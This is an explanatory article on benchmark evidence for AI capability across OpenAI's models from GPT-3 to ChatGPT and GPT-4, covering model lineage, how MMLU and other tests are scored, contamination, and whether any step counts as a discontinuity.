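# What benchmark data show about AI capability from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

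## The models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and how they were tested

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, and ChatGPT is a chatbot that it opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Between the two, OpenAI released a series of models, such as text-davinci-002, that software developers used but most other people never heard of. Outside researchers ran many of these models through the same standard tests, or benchmarks. The scores help show whether the capability of OpenAI's models jumped when ChatGPT appeared, or whether ChatGPT gave ordinary users access to ability that earlier models already had.

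If ability jumped with ChatGPT, ChatGPT should score well above the models that came just before it. If the ability was already latent, some earlier model should score about as high as ChatGPT once a tester finds the right way to ask the questions. The explanation may also differ by subject, for example between arithmetic and factual knowledge. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing which model OpenAI built from which, and what a benchmark score measures.

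### From davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo

The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers reached it through OpenAI's API, which takes text from a program and returns the model's continuation. davinci is a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. That training does not reward doing what a request asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page.

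Instruction tuning is further training that gets a base model to follow instructions. For davinci-instruct-beta, OpenAI used the simplest kind, supervised tuning, in which people write good responses to sample requests and the model continues learning to predict text, now from those responses. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company deployed an early instruction-following model in January 2021. This was most likely davinci-instruct-beta.

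By January 2022 developers also had text-davinci-001, which OpenAI tuned from davinci using a method it called FeedME ("feedback made easy"). *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes FeedME as supervised tuning on human-written responses and on model-written responses that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Given the Moon-landing request, OpenAI's tuned model wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

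In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a base model trained on a mixture of ordinary text and code. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it brand new in *GPT-Fathom*. Ye and colleagues are more cautious and connect it to davinci with only a dashed line in their family tree, because OpenAI's documentation does not explain how the training of the two models differed. OpenAI built its later models on code-davinci-002, and the whole group is called GPT-3.5.

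text-davinci-002, which came out in March 2022, is code-davinci-002 after FeedME tuning. OpenAI did not advertise the change of base model. AIwire (2022) reported in December, a week after ChatGPT's launch, that the company had never announced GPT-3.5 before. Developers had by then been using it for more than half a year.

On 28 November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it made from text-davinci-002 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank several responses to the same request, and OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a response. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model therefore learns from its own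 attempts, whereas under FeedME it copies a fixed collection of good responses. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the release date and the method; Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback.

ChatGPT followed two days later. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described much the same method, applied to conversations. Trainers wrote both sides of sample dialogues, and OpenAI mixed these with its older instruction data, then ran several rounds of ranking and PPO. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, but did not name the model.

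OpenAI released a ChatGPT model for developers, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, on 1 March 2023 and an update, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, that June. Using gpt-3.5-turbo cost a tenth as much as using text-davinci-003, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the newer model is also smaller.

| Model | Available from | Built from | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 | (base model) | none |
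| davinci-instruct-beta | probably January 2021 | davinci | supervised, human-written responses |
| text-davinci-001 | by January 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | (base model) | none |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT, launch version | 30 November 2022 | an unnamed GPT-3.5 model | supervised dialogues, then RLHF |
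| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | tuning for chat |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | update of -0301 | tuning for chat |

Testers can use this tree to separate the effects of changes that reached ChatGPT's users all at once. Comparing davinci with code-davinci-002 shows the effect of a new base model, since neither was instruction-tuned. text-davinci-002 keeps the code-davinci-002 base and adds FeedME, and text-davinci-003 then adds RLHF. These comparisons are not controlled experiments. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so Zheng and colleagues caution that a difference between two models may not come from the method alone.

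### The name "InstructGPT"

The name InstructGPT, which appears in older benchmark papers, can refer to different models. In a March 2022 research paper, OpenAI used it for models it had tuned from GPT-3 with RLHF, but on the API the name was broader. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists its retired models, groups text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 as "InstructGPT models", although the first descends from davinci and the other two from code-davinci-002. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* puts text-davinci-001 under GPT-3 and the other two under GPT-3.5. The research paper's 175-billion-parameter RLHF model had no close match on the API, according to a Chinese-language copy, at cfanz.cn, of a model index that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

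Many specialists assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model because it shared the InstructGPT name, and the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF. One researcher discussed the model's odd habits "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months before learning otherwise, and then published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A commenter on the correction quotes Leike as saying that the top-rated samples for FeedME came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those were RLHF models, then RLHF had a small indirect influence on text-davinci-002, and its training differed less clearly from that of text-davinci-003 than the labels suggest.

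Abbreviated model names can also cause confusion. Scale AI uses "davinci-002" to mean text-davinci-002, but OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a different model, a base model it later offered as a replacement for the original davinci.

### How a benchmark test works

One of the most widely quoted benchmarks for these models is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The question below is invented, but it uses MMLU's format, and the first line follows the wording that Zheng and colleagues used.

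> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about elementary mathematics.
>
> Pencils come in boxes of 12. A teacher needs 150 pencils. How many boxes must she buy?
>
> A. 12
> B. 13
> C. 14
> D. 15
>
> Answer:

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt starts with several solved questions from the same subject, each ending with the correct letter; five is usual for MMLU. The examples may not teach the model much arithmetic, but they show that the answer should be a single letter, which a base model needs to be shown far more than a tuned one does. Ye and colleagues found that davinci could handle a number of tasks zero-shot as long as the prompt ended with the word "Answer". Without that word, the share of usable replies fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried. On some tasks where davinci had given no usable replies zero-shot, such as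 labelling parts of speech, it gave some after three worked examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Asked how many boxes of pencils a teacher needs, for example, the model might write that twelve boxes hold 144 pencils, which is six too few, so the teacher needs 13, option B. A tester can get this by including the reasoning in the prompt's examples. It helps most on problems with several steps. Zheng and colleagues found little benefit on MMLU as a whole, where many questions require recall.

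The tester then scores the model's output, usually in one of two ways. Suppose the correct answer is B, and after "Answer:" a base model gives B a probability of 5%, A 3%, and C and D 1% each. The other 90% goes to continuations that are not an option letter, such as a line break. Probability scoring compares only the four letters, so it picks B and marks the question correct. Free-form scoring lets the model write, then searches the text for a letter. Here the model will most likely write something else and get no mark, even though it ranked the correct option highest of the four. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the original MMLU code used probabilities, whereas they read the letter from the generated text.

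Free-form scoring can therefore put a model's score below chance. The score is roughly the share of questions on which the model gives a readable answer, multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. With four options per question, a model that names a letter half the time, and picks it at random, scores 12.5%. Something like this happened to davinci in the results of Zheng and colleagues, who used free-form scoring throughout. It scored 5.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Zheng and colleagues accept this effect because they think a test should count the ability to follow instructions, but they gave the models one worked example on most tasks to reduce it.

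Scoring free-form answers is defensible if the aim is to measure how useful a model is, but it is less suitable for measuring latent ability. It understates what a base model knows, so part of a tuned model's lead may come from better formatting. Probability scoring needs an API that reports probabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* still listed these as missing from the chat interface in July 2023, so testers could score gpt-3.5-turbo only on the text it wrote. Tuning can also lower a model's free-form score. Mai and Liang found that Claude 3, a later model from Anthropic, answered MMLU questions in whole sentences until they told it to give only a letter.

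Programming benchmarks can be graded automatically by running the model's code against a set of tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. Zheng and colleagues estimated it by generating 100 programs per problem. The pass@1 score is close to what a user gets from asking once, while pass@100 better indicates what the model can produce at all.

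### What the evidence leaves out

The broadest comparison from the time is Stanford's HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee) reports HELM's few-shot tests of 30 models from 12 developers under the same conditions. According to the paper, earlier published results covered only 17.9% of the combinations of model and core task, and HELM raised that to 96%. The first release came out on 17 November 2022, so it doesn't include text-davinci-003, which came out eleven days later, or ChatGPT, which came out thirteen days later. It includes text-davinci-002 under the name "InstructGPT davinci v2". The release's MMLU scores are based on only five of the 57 subjects, so they are a poor match for scores on the full test.

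The launch version of ChatGPT is a more serious absence. The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reports that the public could reach ChatGPT only through OpenAI's website until 1 March 2023, and the company's list of retired models has no chat model older than gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. OpenAI seems never to have offered the November model through the API, which researchers need to run thousands of questions under fixed settings. The substitute has to be gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. This is a reasonable choice because OpenAI stated that gpt-3.5-turbo "is the same model used in the ChatGPT product" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). However, that statement dates from March, and OpenAI had said at the launch that it planned regular updates, so three months of changes could have moved scores in either direction.

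Researchers can no longer fill the gaps or rerun old tests through OpenAI's ordinary API. The company first planned to shut down code-davinci-002 in March 2023, but OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) shows that the model was still in service that June. OpenAI retired davinci, code-davinci-002 and the text-davinci models on 4 January 2024, and the two early versions of gpt-3.5-turbo on 13 September 2024. It scheduled the last GPT-3.5 models for shutdown in September and October 2026, and by mid-November its list of upcoming retirements no longer included any of them. Researchers who doubt an old score can still check the published prompts and outputs, where these exist.

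## Where test scores rose between GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo

On most of the tests run on the whole series, scores rose most with code-davinci-002, the base model behind GPT-3.5. Developers could use its tuned version, text-davinci-002, from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The main exception is mathematics, where scores rose sharply again with gpt-3.5-turbo.

### The rise with the new base model

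*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on the same 16 core tasks just before ChatGPT's release, normally with five worked examples in the prompt. It ranked each model by how often it was more accurate than another model on the same task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. The runner-up, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as davinci.

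Text-davinci-002's lead varied a lot. On MMLU it scored 57.0%, and the next best model, from Anthropic, scored 49.8%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the lead was about 26 points. But when the models had to answer real Google queries from memory, text-davinci-002 only narrowly beat TNLG v2, 38.9% to 38.5%.

The original GPT-3, davinci, did slightly better than text-davinci-002 on one benchmark, RAFT, scoring 67.5% against 66.7%. RAFT is a collection of 11 unusual text-classification tasks. text-davinci-002 scored lower mostly because of one task, deciding whether a study belongs in a systematic review, on which it got 40.8% while several other models got 97.5%. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, it was consistently accurate on the other tasks.

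Liang and colleagues credit instruction tuning for text-davinci-002's lead. Their best evidence is that Anthropic's model, which was also instruction-tuned, came third overall with a tenth of TNLG v2's parameters. But text-davinci-002 differs from davinci in its base model as well as its tuning, and results on HELM's reasoning tests point to the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% without instruction tuning. text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, and no other model scored above 16%.

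Zheng and colleagues later tested the whole OpenAI series under the same settings, so the scores can be compared across models. The table below covers MMLU, GSM8K and three of the other tests they ran. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 reasoning tasks chosen for their difficulty, MATH has problems from high-school competitions, and HumanEval has short programming problems in Python. The prompts for BBH, GSM8K and MATH included worked reasoning. All scores are percentages, and the HumanEval scores are pass@1.

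| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 34.3 | 39.1 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 46.7 | 38.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 60.2 | 10.2 | 24.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 47.3 | 8.5 | 29.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 33.4 | 53.9 |

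The MMLU score doubled between davinci and code-davinci-002, reaching 69.1%. None of the three later models matched that score, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 was 2.5 points short. BBH has the same pattern, with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 almost eight points below code-davinci-002. The pattern also holds on RACE-h, a reading test for high-school students, where davinci scored 35.0%, code-davinci-002 82.3%, and the three later models between 79.5% and 81.4%.

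Part of the rise from davinci may come from better formatting, because Zheng and colleagues used free-form scoring. Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 is fairer because both were tuned with FeedME and differ mainly in their base model. Between these two, the gain is 15 points on MMLU instead of 35, but still 27 on BBH and 32 on GSM8K, so formatting can account for only part of the improvement.

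On HumanEval, by contrast, the score rose by 24 points with the new base model, then by another 28 when OpenAI added RLHF in text-davinci-003. The second gain reflects more programs that were correct on the first attempt, since code-davinci-002 could already solve most of the problems when given many attempts at each.

### Little movement on language tasks

Ye and colleagues tested six models, from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo, on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, finding names in a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scores did not rise steadily across the series. On most tasks gpt-3.5-turbo scored about the same as text-davinci-003, but it was worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech, and identifying how two things in a text are related.

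Without worked examples, no single model was best at everything. code-davinci-002 led on reading comprehension and two kinds of sentiment analysis, and text-davinci-003 led on parts of speech, relations and recognising paraphrases. gpt-3.5-turbo did better on inference between sentences and on the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. RLHF made little difference overall, as text-davinci-003 matched text-davinci-002 on most tasks and was worse on two.

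These results are weaker evidence about the base models than about the later ones. Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on the full datasets. With 100 samples, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. In one test, models had to judge whether a laptop reviewer liked a particular feature, such as the battery. With three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0% and gpt-3.5-turbo 90.8%, a difference that could be mostly due to chance.

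Some of the tasks were also too easy to reveal much progress, so similar scores on them are weak evidence that later models were no better at harder work. On the laptop reviews with no examples, text-davinci-001 scored 85.2% and gpt-3.5-turbo 85.6%, although the older model was still built on the original GPT-3. On HELM's film reviews, about nine models reached roughly 95%, including one with 7.5 billion parameters.

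A small test by Scale AI is consistent with Ye and colleagues' findings on RLHF, at least when the prompt contains examples. Given four examples, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 91.6% for text-davinci-002, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% ahead.

### Mathematics improved again in 2023

From text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the GSM8K score in Zheng and colleagues' table rose from 59.4% to 78.2%, so the share of problems the model got wrong fell by almost half. The MATH score more than doubled, from 15.6% to 33.4%. The score on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, rose from 33.7% to 53.5%.

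On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored well above every earlier model in the series, both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. When the examples in the prompt gave only final answers, Zheng and colleagues found that it scored 39.1%, while code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 all scored between 15% and 19%. This result counts against one possible explanation for the gain, that tuning for chat made the model better at writing out its working.

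The model's scores fell on some other benchmarks, by five points on BBH and almost four on HumanEval. On DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, its score fell from 56.4 to 39.1. The narrow gain suggests that OpenAI worked on mathematics in particular, but Zheng and colleagues do not identify a cause.

There are no comparable scores for ChatGPT as it launched in November 2022, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gain on GSM8K was already present. In January 2023 OpenAI announced an update that it said improved ChatGPT's mathematical capabilities, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which came out about a month later, probably included it. If the update accounts for most of the gain, ChatGPT at launch may have been no better at school mathematics than text-davinci-003.

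These scores can change a lot with an update. In June 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 fell back to 20.4% on MATH, while the HumanEval score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%. (The text of Zheng and colleagues' paper gives the fall on MATH as 32.0% to 15.0%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The GSM8K score hardly changed, at 76.3%, so the gain there looks more secure than the gain on MATH.

The API model also sometimes differed from the one on the website. In September 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 with the GPT-3.5 model then used in ChatGPT. Their GSM8K scores were within about a point of each other, but on HumanEval the website's model scored 69.6%, ten points lower than the API model. gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 is therefore a rough stand-in for what the public was using, even in the month of its release.

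### The same model under different test conditions

On MMLU, text-davinci-002 scores 57.0% in HELM and 62.1% in Zheng and colleagues' main table. The difference most likely comes from the choice of questions. *HELM Lite*, by Liang, Mai and colleagues, lists the five subjects HELM used: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Four of the five are technical, while the full test also has plenty of history, law and other subjects that depend more on reading and recall.

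Using all 57 subjects does not remove the problem. Mai and Liang reran the full test on 25 later models and compared their results with the developers' published scores. Most were close, but Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points lower and GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower.

Even within a single study, a small change to the prompt can change a score. Zheng and colleagues tried two prompt templates on MMLU. One labeled only the answers, with "Answer:", and the other labeled questions "Q:" and answers "A:". The GPT-3.5 models' scores differed by at most 1.1 points between the two. Asking for written reasoning had a larger effect. It lowered code-davinci-002's score from 68.3% to 62.8% but slightly raised gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's to 67.5%, putting it ahead. The order of these two models on MMLU therefore depends on the prompt. The gaps between text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 are also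 too small to support firm conclusions. The 15-point gap between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 supports a much firmer one.

davinci's scores are especially unstable. HELM includes a test in which the model answers a question from a passage, and the score measures how far its words overlap with the correct answer. With three different sets of worked examples, davinci scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 out of 100. Nothing about the model or the questions had changed.

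The scoring method matters even more for a comparison with davinci. The original MMLU paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, used probability scoring and reported 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 model, almost ten points more than Zheng and colleagues found. From that figure, the rise to code-davinci-002 is about 25 points instead of 35. The gap may be somewhat larger if both models are scored by probability, because code-davinci-002 might also score higher with that method.

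HELM has a striking example of how a format can favour a tuned model. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test of elementary science. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* compares two ways of running it on OPT, a base model from Meta, and on Anthropic's tuned model:

- In one version, the model never sees the options side by side. The tester measures how probable the model finds each answer after the question, and adjusts for how probable that answer is on its own. OPT scored 58.6% and Anthropic's model 55.8%.
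- In the other version, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to pick a letter, as in an exam. OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%.

Most of the large science lead that Anthropic's model showed in the exam format came from the format itself, so a tester who used only that format would have overestimated the model's advantage.

HELM Lite could have ranked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 under common conditions, but the announcement by Liang and colleagues gives no scores for them.

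### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Researchers published GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval in 2021, a year after davinci's release, so davinci could not have trained on them. However, code-davinci-002 could have, because its training data included public GitHub repositories, where researchers often post test files. Any contamination would therefore tend to exaggerate the rise in scores from davinci to code-davinci-002.

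Liang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models in HELM are and how much this undermines the scores.

HELM's synthetic reasoning results are hard to explain by memorised answers, because the tests use artificial problems. Some are made of abstract symbols and others are written in ordinary English. On the English version, text-davinci-002 scored 65.1%, and the next best text model scored 29.4%. On the abstract version, code-davinci-002 scored 55.0% and text-davinci-002 scored 47.3%, while no other model passed 40%. The two GPT-3.5 models therefore led at least as clearly on artificial problems as on published exams. Contamination may have inflated particular scores, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise.

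### Why the base model improved

Zheng and colleagues suggest that adding code to the training data improved code-davinci-002's reasoning as well as its programming. The evidence for the programming gain is good. OpenAI's earlier code model, code-cushman-001, solved 21.2% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt with only 12 billion parameters, while davinci, with more than fourteen times as many, solved none.

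The case is much weaker for reasoning and factual knowledge. OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 on more code and newer text than davinci, and probably used more computation. Any of these differences could have raised the scores on MMLU or GSM8K. To separate their effects, a researcher would need two base models that differed in only one of these ways, such as their share of code, and OpenAI released no such pair.

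## Whether any step was a discontinuity

On MMLU, the step to code-davinci-002 equaled almost three years of progress at the earlier rate. That is fast, but AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress. On some other tests, the step equaled more than ten years by the same calculation, mainly because the older models had barely improved. ChatGPT's model showed no gain on MMLU, and its clearest jump, in competition mathematics, equaled about two and a half years.

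### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the past trend. It measures the size by how many years early the progress arrived, and classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

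AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity as the number of years a gain would have taken at the old rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend has not had a discontinuity.

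Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity if it was already fast. A trend can also speed up without jumping. AI Impacts reports that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing, and it treats this change separately from the jumps in the number of books.

Public surprise is a poor guide to whether a step was a discontinuity, because it depends on what people had been following. Someone who had heard nothing about language models since GPT-3 came out would have seen two and a half years of progress at once in ChatGPT. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is famous as a turning point in AI, but AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years.

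### The size of OpenAI's steps

AI Impacts needs at least two earlier points to estimate a trend. For code-davinci-002, it can use davinci, from June 2020, and text-davinci-001, which developers had by January 2022. On the MMLU test run by Zheng and colleagues, the score rose by 12.4 points between those two models, or about 7.8 points a year. code-davinci-002 then added 22.4 points, which would have taken 2.9 years at that rate. Its tuned version was available by March 2022, about two months after the January date. Subtracting those two months leaves a discontinuity of about 2.7 years.

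The table repeats the calculation for four other tests from the same study, before subtracting the two months.

| Test | Gain from davinci to text-davinci-001 | Further gain with code-davinci-002 | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12.4 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| RACE-h | 9.3 | 38.0 | 6.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.5 | 44.6 | about 20 |
| HumanEval | 0.6 | 23.6 | about 60 |
| BBH | −0.5 | 33.0 | no meaningful figure |

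GSM8K and HumanEval pass the ten-year threshold, but neither figure is very informative. The HumanEval figure depends on an earlier gain of 0.6 points, roughly one problem on the test. It also leaves out OpenAI's earlier code model, code-cushman-001; with that model included, code-davinci-002 raised OpenAI's record by only three points. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues, who created the test in 2021, had already reached about 55% by training GPT-3 on such problems and using a second model to check its answers. AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if it clearly breaks with an established trend, and two data points are hardly enough to establish a trend.

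The MMLU figure has the opposite problem, because a score cannot exceed 100%. At 7.8 points a year, even a perfect score would have been only about seven years ahead of text-davinci-001, so no model could have produced a ten-year discontinuity on this measure. Using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, removes the ceiling. This also gives 2.9 years for code-davinci-002, so the ceiling did not distort that step.

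The result is much more sensitive to davinci's starting score. If that score is 43.9%, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with probability scoring, the gain to text-davinci-001 shrinks to 2.8 points and code-davinci-002's step grows to more than 12 years. This comparison mixes two scoring methods, so it is not a better estimate, but it shows that the choice of starting score alone can determine whether a step passes the threshold.

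For ChatGPT, the choice of starting score matters less. On MMLU, it showed no gain over code-davinci-002. On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 beat OpenAI's previous best by 18 points. That gain took a year, but at the rate since davinci it would have taken about eight months. The largest step was on MATH, where the score rose by 17.8 points in the three months after text-davinci-003. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have reached that score about two and a half years later, although the next update lost most of the gain.

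### How the scoring rule can create or hide a jump

HumanEval, GSM8K and MATH give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a problem has five steps that must all be correct, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves about 8% of such problems, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59%. Increasing the reliability of each step by half therefore makes the score more than seven times as high.

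*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in larger models. When the researchers tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic and counted only exactly correct answers, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. When they measured how many characters or tokens separated each answer from the correct one, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one requiring an exact match.

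This is a good reason to distrust the 60-year figure for HumanEval and the zeros that davinci and text-davinci-001 scored on MATH. Either model could have been getting better at parts of the problems while its score stayed at or near zero. But a smoother measure that gives partial credit can hide the point at which a model becomes useful. A sum with one wrong digit is close to correct by edit distance, but it is useless to someone who needs the total.

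In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues replied that some thresholds are real. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared each model's test scores with its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On tests including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose. On the multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the options.

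Their result concerns loss rather than dates, so it does not imply a jump in 2022. GPT-3 was well above chance on MMLU in 2020, when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer choices. If MMLU has such a threshold, GPT-3 had probably crossed it before OpenAI built any of the later models.

### Other companies were improving too

The step at code-davinci-002 is smaller when the comparison includes other developers' models. In HELM, Liang and colleagues charted the best accuracy that any of the 30 models they tested had reached by each date. GPT-3 set a strong baseline, and later gains often came from an Anthropic model from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT.

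MMLU scores from Google and its sister company DeepMind show the same thing. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae and colleagues, 2021) reported 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher, 13 points above text-davinci-001. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.5% for DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, which was smaller but trained on much more text. Google's two results come from *PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) and *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

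| Model | Developer | Date | MMLU (%) | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 60.0 | developer |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 67.5 | developer |
| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 2022 | 69.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 69.3 | developer |
| Flan-PaLM | Google | October 2022 | 75.2 | developer |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 66.6 | Zheng and colleagues |
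| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 83.7 | Zheng and colleagues |

Three models from three research groups reached 67% to 70% in 2022. Code-davinci-002 reached its score only about seven months earlier than the trend from GPT-3 (43.9%) to Gopher (60.0%) would predict, but 2.7 years earlier than the trend in OpenAI's own models would predict. The step in OpenAI's series therefore looks sharp partly because the company rarely released new base models.

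ChatGPT's model probably scored below the best model on MMLU when it launched. Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2% a month earlier, almost nine points above gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Part of that lead came from the method, because Chung and colleagues had Flan-PaLM reason through each question several times and took the most common answer. When it answered directly, Flan-PaLM scored 72.2%, still 5.6 points ahead. The lead is likely but not certain, because the tests were not identical and independent reruns of later models have differed from developers' scores by up to five points. Google had not given the public access to Flan-PaLM, so very few people could compare the two.

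### GPT-4 was a clearer advance

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the first version of GPT-4 scored 83.7% on MMLU, 17 points above gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and 14.6 above code-davinci-002. OpenAI's own figure was 86.4%. GPT-4 got about half as many questions wrong as code-davinci-002. It also beat gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on all 24 benchmarks in the study, although only narrowly on the one for toxic language. Compared with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, its score rose from 53.5% to 82.2% on mathematics problems translated into other languages, but by only five points on MATH.

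GPT-4 was not a discontinuity on MMLU. OpenAI's best score had risen by about 20 points a year between davinci and code-davinci-002. At that rate, GPT-4's gain would have taken about nine months, and it took roughly a year. On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to gains near the top, the earlier rate would have produced the gain in about a year, about as long as it did take.

### Long-run measures of capability

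A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to follow progress for many years. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fit the formula

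score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

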